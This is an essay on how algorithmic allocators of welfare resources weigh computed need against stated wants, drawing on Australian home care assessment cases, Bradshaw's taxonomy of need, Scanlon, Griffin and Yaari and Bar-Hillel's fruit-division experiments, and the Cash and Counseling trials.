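# Computed needs and stated wants in the algorithmic allocation of scarce welfare resources

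## Kinds of need, kinds of want, and the decisions an allocator makes

Welfare programmes and charities hand out home care, cash, food and housing, usually under scarcity, meaning that eligible people require more in total than the programme has to give. An allocator is any rule, statistical model or AI system that decides, or advises on, who receives the good, how much, in what order and in what form. Many allocators work from a computed need, which is a person's need as a formula or model derives it from an assessment or records. People usually also say what they would like to receive, whether by applying, answering an interviewer, ranking options or bidding, and this stated want often differs from the computed need.

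Computed need and stated want differed for Graham Crossan, an 80-year-old Melbourne man with advanced motor neurone disease, whose case appears in HelloCare's *Algorithm denies Melbourne man with MND critical home care funding* (2026). He cannot walk, eat or speak independently, and he breathes with a ventilator. His funding had once paid for at least 14 hours of carer help a week, but rising costs had cut that to about nine and a half. He and his wife Gaynor, who is 79 and has injured herself trying to move him alone, expected a reassessment to bring the highest level of home support. Instead, a letter told them that he did not qualify for more support, so the lost hours were not restored. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which involves no machine learning, determined his level. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*,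 the tool's classification algorithm applies written rules to the assessor's answers and assigns one of eight levels.

### Bradshaw's four kinds of need

Such disagreements long predate the software. In *Taxonomy of social need*, Bradshaw (1972) pointed out that British administrators and researchers were using the word "need" in four senses, often without noticing which one they meant.

Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that experts set, such as the British Medical Association's standard for an adequate diet. Felt need is want, which researchers measure by asking people whether they feel they need a service. Expressed need is felt need turned into action, as when someone joins a waiting list. People are in comparative need if they have the same characteristics as those who receive a service but don't receive it themselves. Some local health authorities of the time picked out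 babies for special attention in this way, using signs such as a forceps delivery or an older mother.

A computed need is usually normative, because somebody chose which questions to ask, how much each answer should count and how much hardship is enough. It becomes comparative when a model learns from past awards, because the model then identifies people who resemble earlier recipients. Bradshaw saw that the manual version of this comparison doesn't establish the level at which anyone ought to be supplied, and the computed version has the same weakness. If an agency gave everybody too little last year, a model trained on those awards will learn the shortage along with the need. A stated want is a felt need when a person voices it to an interviewer and an expressed need when the person applies or bids.

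None of the four kinds of need is a plain measurement. A normative standard includes a judgement about which conditions a society should not tolerate, and experts disagree about that. Felt need depends on whether people know a service exists and are willing to admit a loss of independence. It may also be too high if some people ask for help they could do without. Waiting lists exclude people who never apply.

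Bradshaw gave each person a plus or a minus on the four definitions of need, in the order normative, felt, expressed, comparative. Someone marked + + − + lives in bad housing by the council's standard, wants to move and resembles existing tenants, but has never joined the waiting list. Someone marked + − − + receives a health visitor's visit after a birth without having wanted it. Four yes-or-no tests allow sixteen patterns, but Bradshaw lists twelve because he assumes that nobody demands a service without feeling a need for it. His housing example slightly weakens that assumption, since he notes that waiting lists include people who have already solved their housing problem but never withdrew, so an agency's records can show demand from people who no longer want the service.

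Bradshaw meant the taxonomy to help policymakers make decisions. A researcher would count the people in each pattern, and the policymaker would say openly which patterns the council ought to serve first. The council might, for instance, put people who qualify but never applied ahead of applicants whose housing already meets the standard. Bradshaw says that the taxonomy does not determine which patterns should come first.

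Expressed need is close to revealed preference, the economist's term for a preference inferred from what a person chooses, accepts, refuses or waits for. Such inferences easily go wrong. When Australia replaced its previous home care programme in late 2025, the 293,000 people in it held $4.2 billion in unspent funds, around $14,000 each. A minister cited the unspent money as a reason for a better assessment system. In *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, published in Pearls and Irritations, aged care specialists Kathy Eagar and Paul Sadler reply that some clients were saving for a crisis, while others were waiting for services to start or could find no workers to hire. They grant that some people did need less than their full budget, but find no evidence of how common that was. The same unspent balance could therefore reflect several different levels of need.

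### How badly off, how much better off, and what they ask for

Allocators can also go astray by running together three quantities that sound alike.

Deprivation is how badly off someone is now. One way to measure it is by the gap between what a person has and what would meet the need. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, a woman who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and can get 1,500 has a claim to 500 more. Expected benefit is how much better off a person is predicted to be with the resource than without it. As a formula it is

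expected benefit = predicted outcome with the resource − predicted outcome without it.

The stated want is what the person asks for, and it need not track either of the others.

Suppose a housing office has one vacant flat and three households on its waiting list. The office predicts how many nights each household will spend in settled housing over the coming year, with and without the flat. It also asks each household to rank six flats the office expects to let that year, including the vacant one. The figures are invented.

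| Household | Settled nights without the flat | Settled nights with the flat | Gain | Rank it gives this flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a couple sleeping in a car | 40 | 140 | 100 | 4th |
| B: a mother and two children in a hostel | 120 | 350 | 230 | 5th |
| C: a man on his sister's sofa | 290 | 350 | 60 | 1st |

Suppose a housing office has one flat to give to one of three households. Household A is the worst off, but it has lost three tenancies, and the office expects it to lose this one too unless it also gets a support worker. Household B would gain the most, but the flat is an hour from the children's school. Household C is in the least trouble and likes the flat best, because the applicant's sister lives on the same street. An office that allocates by deprivation would house A, one that allocates by expected benefit would house B, and one that allocates by stated want would house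 C. Each office could sincerely say that it gave the flat to the household that needed it most.

The office can trade deprivation against benefit by giving extra weight to gains that go to the worst off. If a settled night for A counts k times as much as a night for B, A's 100 nights outweigh B's 230 when k is above 2.3. Whether 2.3 is a large weight is a moral question. Wants also affect the benefit estimate. B's gain of 230 nights assumes that the mother accepts the flat, which she ranked fifth of six. If the office counts a refusal as no gain, B's expected benefit falls below A's when the chance of refusal exceeds about 57 per cent.

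Researchers have found that need and expected benefit also diverge in real programmes. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026), a study of China's Dibao social assistance, observes that the poorest households often have the most urgent claim but may not be the most likely to escape poverty soon. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) applied machine learning to data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to target on both impact and deprivation. Targeting on deprivation alone looked unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reaches much the same conclusion about targeting by risk, which means serving the people with the worst predicted outcomes first.

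That paper also explains why agencies still target by risk. An agency can check a prediction of how badly off people are by observing them. My three-household example gave outcomes both with and without the flat, but an agency can never observe both for the same household. It has to estimate the gain by comparing different households, and real datasets often hold too little information to do that reliably.

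### Four decisions

An allocator has to decide who is eligible, who comes first, how much each person gets and what form the help takes. An agency may use different rules for these decisions, and changing one rule can leave the others unchanged.

Australia's home care system decides how much funding a person gets separately from how soon they get it. One algorithm sets the funding classification and another sets the priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government has since announced, in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Priority aged care for people with Motor Neurone Disease*, that older people with motor neurone disease will have urgent priority and receive their full funding within a month of approval. It expects to help about 600 people a year. The disease progresses quickly,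 so this matters enormously to people waiting in the queue, but it does little for someone who already has a package and finds it too small.

The amount of care can also change while eligibility stays the same. In a case before England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a council reviewed a disabled woman's care in November 2024 and found no change in her eligible needs. It still cut her package from 63 hours a week to 51.5 because it had revised its view of how many hours those needs took. A 2026 record of the Michigan Office of Administrative Hearings concerns a steeper cut, from 27.5 hours of personal care a week to 10.75. The notice cited a lower level of help with daily activities than at the previous assessment, and also mentioned that other adults lived in the home all week. Hours of paid care depend on both what a person cannot do and who else an agency assumes will help.

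Philosophers' distinction between needs and satisfiers, the things that meet those needs, helps an allocator decide what form help should take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of recreation. Everyone may need some, but music meets the need for one person and only mountain walking will do for another. Two people with the same computed need can do best with different things, or with money instead of an in-kind benefit (a particular good or service).

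A want can therefore deserve no weight in one of these decisions and full weight in another. Household C's fondness for his sister's street is no evidence that he is homeless, and it gives the office no reason to move him up the queue. Once the office has decided to house him, the same fondness is an excellent reason to offer him that flat and not an identical one across town. Requests about amount fall somewhere in between. An agency may reasionably want evidence before it grants more hours than the assessment supports, while a person who asks for fewer hours can often just have fewer. (Whether a need should outweigh a want when they collide over the same decision is a moral question, and a separate one.)

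The four decisions affect each other. If the mother in household B holds out for a flat near the school, her choice of form lengthens her stay in the hostel and makes her place in the queue worth less to her than it looked.

### Scores, cut-offs and errors

To make any of these decisions mechanically, an allocator normally reduces the answers to a need score, a number that summarises computed need. It can rank people by score and serve them from the top until the supply runs out. Or it can compare each score with a cut-off, the value at which a person becomes eligible or moves from one level of support to the next. Upturn's *Calculated Need* (2026) explains that Missouri applicants for home care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, must reach 18 points. Cut-offs are normative need in Bradshaw's sense, and they vary as he said expert standards would.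 Upturn applied the rules of five jurisdictions to the assessment of a real person who had lost eligibility in Missouri. The person qualified under the rules of Nebraska and Mississippi but not those of New Jersey, Missouri or Washington, DC.

How answers become a score depends on the kind of allocator. In a points system, people set the weights by hand. They might give 6 points for needing help to bathe, 6 for being unable to cook and 3 for a recent fall. An applicant with all three has 15 points and gets nothing if the cut-off is 18. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) calls the broader practice categorical prioritisation, and argues that predictive algorithms in American social policy would replace such hand-made rules more than the free judgement of caseworkers. A regression also uses a weighted sum of answers, but a computer estimates the weights from past cases so that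 the sum predicts a chosen outcome as closely as possible. A regression fitted to the hours of care that earlier clients received will rank the same applicants differently from one fitted to their later hospital admissions. A language model takes the answers as text, together with written instructions, and generates a reply piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. The reply may be a score, a ranking or a recommendation with reasons. The applicant has no short list of weights to add up, and a change of wording that would not affect a points total may change the result.

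Any method can make two kinds of error. Exclusion error is leaving out someone who meets the programme's own definition of need, and inclusion error is serving someone who does not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households meet the definition, and the programme serves the 200 with the highest scores, of whom 130 qualify. It misses 70 of the 200 households in need, an exclusion error of 35 per cent, and 70 of the 200 households it serves do not qualify, an inclusion error of 35 per cent. If the programme gets enough money to lower the cut-off and serve 300 households, and 160 of them qualify, exclusion error falls to 20 per cent and inclusion error rises to about 47 per cent. With the same score, moving the cut-off generally reduces one error and increases the other, and only a better score can reduce both.

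*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, describes research on targeting as "largely a literature of error rates". Much of this research concerns the proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or consumption from observable traits such as its housing and assets. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries target social programmes this way. Error rates suit these tests because researchers can survey what a sample of households consumes and compare it with the estimate.

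Home care has no such easy check. Where the law makes a tool's output the official classification, the programme has no other definition of need, so a rating that is too low does not show up as an error. Finding the error takes a second, independent judgement, such as a clinician's. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman called the assessment tool a "technological black box" in October 2026 and recommended that officials be able to substitute their own decision. But the investigation, as EconoTimes reports, did not check the tool's results against clinical judgement or estimate how often it gets a case like Crossan's wrong.

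## Whether a need outweighs a want

An applicant can accept that her need score is accurate and still want something else. She might agree that she needs nine hours a week of help with washing and dressing, but ask instead for six hours and a lift to choir practice. If the agency overrides her, it has to explain why her computed need should count for more than her stated want. It can't do this by defending the accuracy of the score, which she already accepts.

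One influential explanation in moral philosophy is T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975), which describes a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference makes the man's claim to others' help with the monument as strong as a claim to help getting enough to eat.

### The man and his monument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

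1. To judge whose claim is stronger, people need some standard for comparing what different people gain and lose.
2. A standard is subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people concerned, and objective if it rests on anything else.
3. The man would trade a decent diet for the monument. A subjective standard therefore makes his claim to help with the monument at least as strong as his claim to help with food.
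4. His claim to help with the monument is in fact weaker.
5. So the standard people use when they judge claims on one another is objective.

The opening of *Preference and urgency*, in Scanlon's 2003 reprint, defends step 1. Utilitarians have to compare people's gains and losses, but so does anyone who wants to judge whether shares are equal or to defend a system of rights. Only a theory that starts from rights and treats them as needing no defence could avoid the comparison. A housing office with one flat for three households has to compare what each would gain or lose.

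Under Step 2, a standard counts as objective even if it gives preferences nearly all the weight and hunger only a little. The conclusion therefore rules out judging claims by preferences alone, but an agency could accept it and still give preferences a great deal of weight.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is an intuition. To test it fairly, suppose that the monument would cost the helpers exactly as much as the food, and that the man understands what going hungry will do to him. If his claim to food still seems stronger, something other than his preferences must make it so. A subjective standard also has other awkward results. A person could strengthen his claim on others by caring more about an expensive project. Someone with adaptive preferences, who has learned to want little because little was available, would have a claim to very little.

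All this concerns the man's claims on other people and leaves open what he may do with money he already has. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to treating a cash benefit as aid that the givers may keep controlling. He argues that a cash transfer is income, just as a wage is, and that if it is bad to spend a benefit on a religious monument, it is equally bad to spend wages on one. He makes an exception for people who are mentally unfit to manage their spending.

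Bruenig is right that the monument case does not support policing how people spend a benefit. The case compares two requests for help, and a person who has received the money has already had his request granted. Bruenig's comparison with wages is weaker, because a law against spending wages on monuments would take away something the man already had, while a legislature that chooses to provide meals instead of money does not.

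The case is harder if the man spends his food money on stone and comes back hungry. His claim to food is as urgent as before. If the agency pays again, other people have in effect bought part of the monument, and if it refuses, it leaves him without food because of a choice it allowed him to make. Luck egalitarians hold that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for disadvantages they are responsible for, so they would lean towards refusing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson finds that doctrine harsh because it abandons people who have been careless. Scanlon's argument does not settle the disagreement, because it ranks claims by their kind and not by how they arose.

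### Why food should count for more

The five steps describe how people judge, but they don't show that people are right to judge that way. Scanlon himself thought the reasons for using objective standards seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning could become circular if someone asks why food is more urgent than a monument and is told that people owe it to each other to feed the hungry, while a monument is a private project. If she then asks why people owe each other food, the obvious reply is that hunger is urgent.

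One way to avoid circularity is to find a source of urgency that does not already include the duty to help. In *Well-Being and Objectivity*, Wisniewski (2011) considers a natural source and a conventional one, and doubts both.

On the natural account, urgent interests are those that keep people alive and functioning, since a person needs reasonable health to form or pursue any desires at all. This account needs a definition of health that does not depend on value judgements. Christopher Boorse defines health as the statistically typical functioning of the body's parts within a reference class of people of the same age, sex and race. The classes have to be chosen with care, because a heavy drinker's liver is typical among heavy drinkers. Elselijn Kingma objects that no natural fact favours Boorse's classes over others, so choosing them is itself a social judgement. Her objection seems to me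 strongest in marginal cases. Nobody proposes a reference class that would make starvation healthy, but an assessor's decision about how much stiffness is normal at 80 depends heavily on the class chosen.

On the conventional account, an interest is urgent because a society agrees that it is. Wisniewski points out that no society agrees unanimously. A majority's decision gives an outvoted person a reason to be prudent, but no reason to think the majority is right. People also belong to several groups at once, such as a church and a nation, whose conventions conflict. He abandons urgency and looks to autonomy for an objective part of well-being, which he thinks implies that people own their bodies and minds. Recognizing that ownership would do little to help hungry people, since they already own their bodies.

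Scanlon (1996) later took a different approach in *The Status of Well-Being*, accepting that standards for comparing people contain moral ideas and arguing that this is not a problem. John Rawls would compare people's shares of income, liberties and other all-purpose goods, and Amartya Sen would compare what people are able to do and be. One person's life can go far better than another's even if the two score the same on both measures. Scanlon explains that Rawls and Sen meant to measure only the parts of a life that social institutions are responsible for, and that the rest is up to the individual.

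Policymakers cannot measure well-being first and assign responsibility afterwards, because how well a life goes depends partly on whether the person succeeds in her main aims, and choosing those aims is plausibly her own business. A rule for a whole population has to apply before anyone knows what each person's aims will be. The rule-makers can tell officials to promote each person's well-being, whatever it turns out to consist of, or they can promise particular kinds of help that everybody has reason to want. Scanlon calls this choice a substantive moral one. An argument for a principle would be circular if it assumed that principle, but he thinks it unrealistic to demand that the argument contain no moral ideas at all.

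I find this a good answer, though it will disappoint anyone who wants a need score to settle disputes. When a home care assessment gives points for help with bathing but none for getting to church, the agency is deciding what the state owes and what it leaves to the individual. Someone can disagree with that decision without misreading the data. The agency can defend its list only by giving moral reasons, and applicants can reasonably ask to hear them.

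### Needed for what?

The political theorist Brian Barry doubted that needs had any special force of their own. He held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that the need matters morally only because of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Mary needs a hat". We can ask what she needs it for, and the answer might be that she wants to avoid sunburn. Barry granted that in some core cases the context leaves only a narrow range of ends, such as health, but he thought that even then the need got its importance from the end.

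David Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, the purpose can be almost anything, as when an arsonist needs a match to start a fire. In the categorical sense, a person needs whatever she must have to avoid harm, so the purpose is already part of the meaning. It would be bizarre, for example, to ask what a baby needs its nappy changed for. Wiggins denies that avoiding harm is a further end of the kind Barry wanted spelled out, because to have a categorical need is to be harmed by going without.

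The man needs marble to build his monument, and he needs food to live. If Barry is right, these two statements have the same form, so anyone who wants to put food first must argue that living matters more than building. Wiggins can say that the man will be harmed without food but only disappointed without marble. But a devout man may well reply that failing his god would harm him more than hunger would.

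Harry Frankfurt's account of need gives this reply some support. Frankfurt separates needs that depend on a desire the person could drop, needs that depend on a desire he cannot get rid of, such as an addiction, and needs that depend on no desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. He thinks going without harms a person in the last two cases. So if the man cannot stop wanting his monument, it seems to count as a need with real moral weight on Frankfurt's account. Wiggins has more grounds for resisting this conclusion, because he also considers how grave the harm would be, how inflexible the need is and whether something else would do instead, such as a smaller monument that the man's god might accept.

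David Miller counts people as harmed when they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society, so food is a need everywhere and literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. The encyclopedia raises the sceptical worry that refrigerators, central heating and the internet began as wants and became needs once everybody expected to have them. A sceptic concludes that a need is just a desire whose satisfaction has become socially expected. Miller can answer that the standard of decency has changed, and that people who fall below the present one suffer a real harm. This does mean that a list of needs goes out of date.

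Even if Wiggins is right about the meaning of the word, Barry's question, "in order to do what?", is a good one to ask about an allocator. Some allocators produce a computed minimum, the smallest amount of a good that a model says a person requires to avoid a defined harm. Whoever defined the harm has already answered Barry's question. Two tools could both report the hours of care a person "needs", with one calculating the hours that keep her out of hospital and the other the hours that let her wash every day. The figures might differ by half and both be correct.

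### The scholars who wanted a library

James Griffin considers a group of scholars who have to choose between a library extension and exercise equipment that would be good for their health. The equipment meets a need, while the extension satisfies only an informed desire, which depends on aims peculiar to scholars. They prefer the extension, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone had an obligation to give them the equipment instead. He concludes that needs do not always take priority over well-informed wants.

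Griffin's example is compatible with Scanlon's view, though it looks like a counterexample. Scanlon compares how much a person can ask of others for different purposes, whereas Griffin compares two ways of helping the same people, who would bear the loss themselves if they chose badly. If the money could go either to the scholars' library or to a clinic in the next town, the scholars' preference would no longer settle the matter, because the patients would lose if the library were funded. Of the four decisions an allocator makes, the one in Griffin's example is about the form of help, where the case for considering people's wants is strongest.

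Griffin's example is also easier to accept because the need in it is mild. Without exercise equipment, the scholars could still go for walks. If the choice were between a library and insulin for the diabetic scholars, the group's preference for books would seem much less decisive, at least if the scholars without diabetes had outvoted those with it. A group's preference can hide a member's serious need, so an agency that wants to follow Griffin should find out whether the people who prefer the library are the same people who would go without what they need.

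Critics charge that distribution by need is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's choices for her own good. To treat everybody alike, an outside body must decide what people need. The critics object that this gives outsiders too many chances to make mistakes, and that people should judge for themselves how much a need matters compared with the other things they care about.

Several defenders of need, including David Braybrooke, Len Doyal and Ian Gough, reply that the people whose needs are in question can help decide what counts as a need and how to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply and concludes that some procedures are paternalistic but distribution by need is not inherently so. I think this is right as far as it goes, but helping to write a rule is different from agreeing to its effect on you. A woman who sat on the panel that designed an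 assessment may still get a shower rail from it when she wanted a friendlier carer.

The charge of paternalism also applies to fewer decisions than critics suggest. An agency that declines to fund the man's monument is protecting the other people who want the money, not overruling him for his own good. For the same reason, refusing to increase someone's hours of care may be mean or mistaken, but it is hardly paternalistic. Paternalism becomes a serious objection when the agency insists on choosing the form of a person's allotted share, or presses help on someone who has declined it.

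### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Philosophers' intuitions about monuments and libraries may not be widely shared. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, *Social Choice and Welfare*, 1984) tested whether ordinary people treat needs and tastes differently when the numbers are the same.

Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they can't trade afterwards. In the version about needs, both value the fruit only for its vitamin F, and more is always better. Doctors have found that Jones's body obtains 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's obtains 50 milligrams from either fruit.

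Equalising the outcome starts with giving Smith all the avocados, since they are useless to Jones. If Jones receives *g* grapefruit, he gets 100*g* milligrams. Smith receives the other 12 − *g* grapefruit and all 12 avocados, and gets 50(12 − *g*) + 600, or 1,200 − 50*g*. The two amounts are equal when 150*g* = 1,200, so Jones should have 8 grapefruit and Smith should have 4, along with the avocados. Each man then gets 800 milligrams. Splitting both fruits evenly would give them only 600 each. The largest total, 1,800 milligrams, comes from giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, but then Jones gets 1,200 and Smith 600.

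In the version about tastes, Jones detests avocados but loves grapefruit and would pay up to a dollar a pound for it. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The men are in the same tax bracket. If each fruit counts as a pound, the arithmetic is the same as before, with cents in place of milligrams.

In a third version, the two men differ in their beliefs. Both again want only vitamin F, but Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams and an avocado none, while Smith believes that each contains 50. The true figures are not available.

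Different people answered each version by choosing the most just of five divisions. The outcomes below are in milligrams, cents or believed milligrams.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Outcome for Jones | Outcome for Smith | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
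| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the numbers described needs, 82 per cent chose the division of the fruit that equalised the outcome, but only 28 per cent did when the numbers described tastes. The most popular choice for tastes was the division with the largest total, though no division won a majority. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared the answers with nine formal rules for dividing goods, including utilitarianism, which maximises the total, and maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Each rule gives the same answer for needs as for tastes, because each works from the numbers alone.

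The difference grew when the researchers made Smith harder to satisfy. When they cut the amount his body got from each fruit from 50 milligrams to 20, equalising meant leaving Jones only 4 grapefruit, yet 82 per cent of a new group of 146 people still equalised. When they cut the price Smith would pay from 50 cents to 20, just 6 per cent of 102 people equalised, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. It seems that most people will give someone extra fruit to make up for a poor metabolism, but not to make up for liking the fruit less.

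When the problem concerned the men's beliefs instead, a third of people ignored those beliefs and split both fruits evenly, although each man, going by his own beliefs, would have preferred 9 grapefruit for Jones and the rest of the fruit for Smith. Since that made the even split look like coercion, Yaari and Bar-Hillel devised another problem without this complication. A father leaves $1,000 to two sons who are not on speaking terms. One is sure that the estate is worth $1,200, and the other is sure that it is worth $800. Of 62 people, 52 per cent gave the sons $500 each, and 48 per cent gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

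An agency that allocates by stated wants can't tell from a bid or a ranking alone whether it reflects a taste, which the agency might respect, or a mistake, which it might try to correct. Suppose Jones and Smith would each pay a cent per milligram of vitamin F. Their different beliefs about the fruit would then lead to the same offers as the different tastes did. Jones would offer a dollar for a grapefruit, and Smith would offer 50 cents for either fruit.

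The respondents were an unusual group. They were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, mostly aged 18 to 23 and born in Israel, except for those who answered the inheritance problem, who came from lecture and seminar audiences. The applicants were given the problem at the end of their entrance examination, without instructions, and had five minutes for it. Many probably thought it was part of the test, which may have encouraged them to look for a correct answer, and equal outcomes are neat enough to look like one. However, economists and economics students in Israel and the United States gave almost identical answers to the original needs problem. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit that they have no evidence of how people would divide real goods.

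Even with a better sample, the experiment would not directly test whether a need outweighs a want, because each version gave both men needs or both men tastes. In the needs version, neither man was ill or going hungry. More vitamin was always better, and no minimum separated an urgent shortage from a mild one. Some of the difference between the versions may also come from the units, because milligrams of vitamin in two bodies are easier to compare than the prices two men would pay.

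Calling something a need did not settle how people divided it, either. In another problem the men needed different vitamins, but the outcomes they could reach were the same as in the original. Of 110 people, 37 per cent chose equal outcomes, and 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which only 2 per cent had chosen before. One of the five options was missing by mistake, but only 8 per cent had picked it in the original. The unequal outcome probably appealed to people because it evenly split the avocados, now the only fruit that both men could use.

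Yaari and Bar-Hillel would reject a rule of distribution if its results differed significantly from people's considered judgements. I think that gives lay judgements too much authority. They can show that people draw a distinction that a single number cannot represent, and they can help an agency predict that the public will find a rule unfair, but they cannot show that the distinction is justified. Scanlon's fourth step and the 82 per cent are the same sort of evidence, an intuition that many people share. His worry about circularity would be just as pressing if everybody shared it.

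### Needs that could absorb the whole budget

If needs take priority over wants, one very expensive need could leave nothing for anyone else. Kidney dialysis and organ transplants are already expensive, and medicine keeps finding new ways to prolong life, so a health service could in principle spend its entire budget on needs and still leave some unmet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "bottomless pit" objection and notes that the problem gets worse if the needs of people in other countries also count.

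Yaari and Bar-Hillel came close to testing this by worsening Smith's metabolism again, so that he gets 9.1 milligrams from each grapefruit. Giving both men the same amount, about 200 milligrams each, now leaves Jones 2 grapefruit. Only 38 per cent of 52 people chose this division. Another 27 per cent left Jones 6 grapefruit and gave Smith the rest.

The change in responses is easier to understand when Jones's loss is compared with Smith's gain. Every grapefruit moved from Jones to Smith takes 100 milligrams from Jones. In the original problem it gave Smith 50, so Jones lost 2 milligrams for each one Smith gained. The ratio rose to 5 to 1 in the harder version, and support for equal outcomes stayed at 82 per cent. When Smith gained only 9.1 milligrams per grapefruit, the ratio was about 11 to 1, and cutting Jones from 6 grapefruit to 2 would take 400 milligrams from him and give Smith about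 36. Equalising was still the most common answer, but most respondents were no longer willing to impose that loss on Jones. Answers from only 52 people about an imaginary vitamin can't establish where a health service should stop, but they suggest that people can put needs first and still have a limit in mind.

Defenders of need similarly reply that the objection assumes a need must either override everything or count for nothing. They argue that a need's weight could instead depend on the resources available, the burden that meeting it would place on others, and how the people involved are related. This is sensible, but an agency would still have to decide where to set the limit.

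Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to set a limit on needs. He asks how much health insurance people would buy if they had no idea which illnesses they would get and had to give up other things to pay for it. Since people differ in how much risk they will accept, he takes the level of cover that most of them would choose and makes that the level the state must provide. Nobody would spend their entire income insuring against every possible illness, so needs can't use up the whole budget. But this makes the limit on needs depend on other people's wants. A patient whose treatment costs more than most people would have insured for has no claim to it under Dworkin's scheme, however ill she is and however much cover she would have bought herself.

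## What a stated want is evidence of

Dworkin's insurance scheme assumes that people's choices deserve some weight. That weight could come from a person's knowledge or from their authority over their own life. A woman who asks her home care agency for a visit at seven instead of nine may know that her joints are worst at dawn, which the assessment did not cover. Her request is then evidence about what would do her good. She is also entitled to decide how her morning goes, whether or not she judges well what would do her good. John Stuart Mill relied on both considerations in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and that a person's own way of living is best simply "because it is his own mode".

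Evidence can defeat the appeal to knowledge. Suppose the agency finds that clients who switch from nine o'clock to seven sleep worse and report more pain, and that nothing sets this woman apart from them. Her request is then a poor guide to her comfort. If a model could forecast every client's well-being better than the client could, the appeal to knowledge would fail entirely. The woman would still have her authority, because it never depended on the accuracy of her forecasts, just as a surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent.

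Her authority over the decision is limited by its effects on others and by her ability to make it freely. The agency can point out that someone else would have to stay in bed until noon if she took the early slot. It might also find that she does not understand the choice, or that her son is dictating her answers. A forecast that her choice will turn out badly does not limit her authority. In practice, officials may still infer from "she has chosen badly" that "she cannot choose", which would let evidence about outcomes count against her authority indirectly. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, rules out that inference by providing that an unwise decision does not in itself show incapacity.

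### The Cash and Counseling trials

If people know things about their care that an agency does not, those who control their own care should fare better than people with similar needs whose care is controlled by an agency. Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey tested this in the Cash and Counseling trials, which from 1998 to 2002 enrolled people eligible for Medicaid home care. *Cash & Counseling* (Brown, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) reports that 2,008 adults joined in Arkansas, 1,755 in New Jersey and 1,818 in Florida, along with 1,002 Florida children. Researchers randomly assigned half the participants to be offered a monthly allowance and left the other half with agency care.

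To receive the allowance, each person needed a spending plan that a counsellor had approved, and a bookkeeping service paid the workers. People could name a relative or friend to manage the allowance for them. They could also hire relatives, though not spouses in Arkansas. The computed need still determined the amount. Arkansas paid $8 for each hour in a person's care plan, then cut the total by an average of 14 per cent because agencies had historically delivered fewer hours than they planned. A plan of 45 hours a month therefore gave about $310, close to the state's median of $313. The median for adults was $829 in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey.

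*Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (Carlson, Dale and colleagues, 2005) compared the adults' answers nine months after they joined. The comparison covers everyone who got the offer, including people who never took it up. "Daily living" means eating, dressing, bathing, using the toilet and getting in and out of bed.

| Group | Had the allowance at nine months | Unmet need with daily living: offered allowance / agency care | Very satisfied with overall care: offered allowance / agency care |
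|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 18–64 | 77% | 26% / 41% | 71% / 42% |
| New Jersey, 18–64 | 61% | 46% / 55% | 52% / 35% |
| Florida, 18–59 | 54% | 27% / 34% | 68% / 48% |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 72% | 36% / 37% | 68% / 54% |
| New Jersey, 65 and over | 61% | 44% / 58% | 57% / 37% |
| Florida, 60 and over | 39% | 43% / 47% | 50% / 47% |

The differences for older Floridians could be due to chance. So could the difference in unmet need for older people in Arkansas, although that group reported fewer unmet needs with housework and transport. Carlson and colleagues made 66 comparisons of falls, bedsores, hospital stays and similar problems among adults. Twelve were significant at the 5 per cent level, all in favour of the people with the offer. Critics had feared that untrained workers would put frail people at risk.

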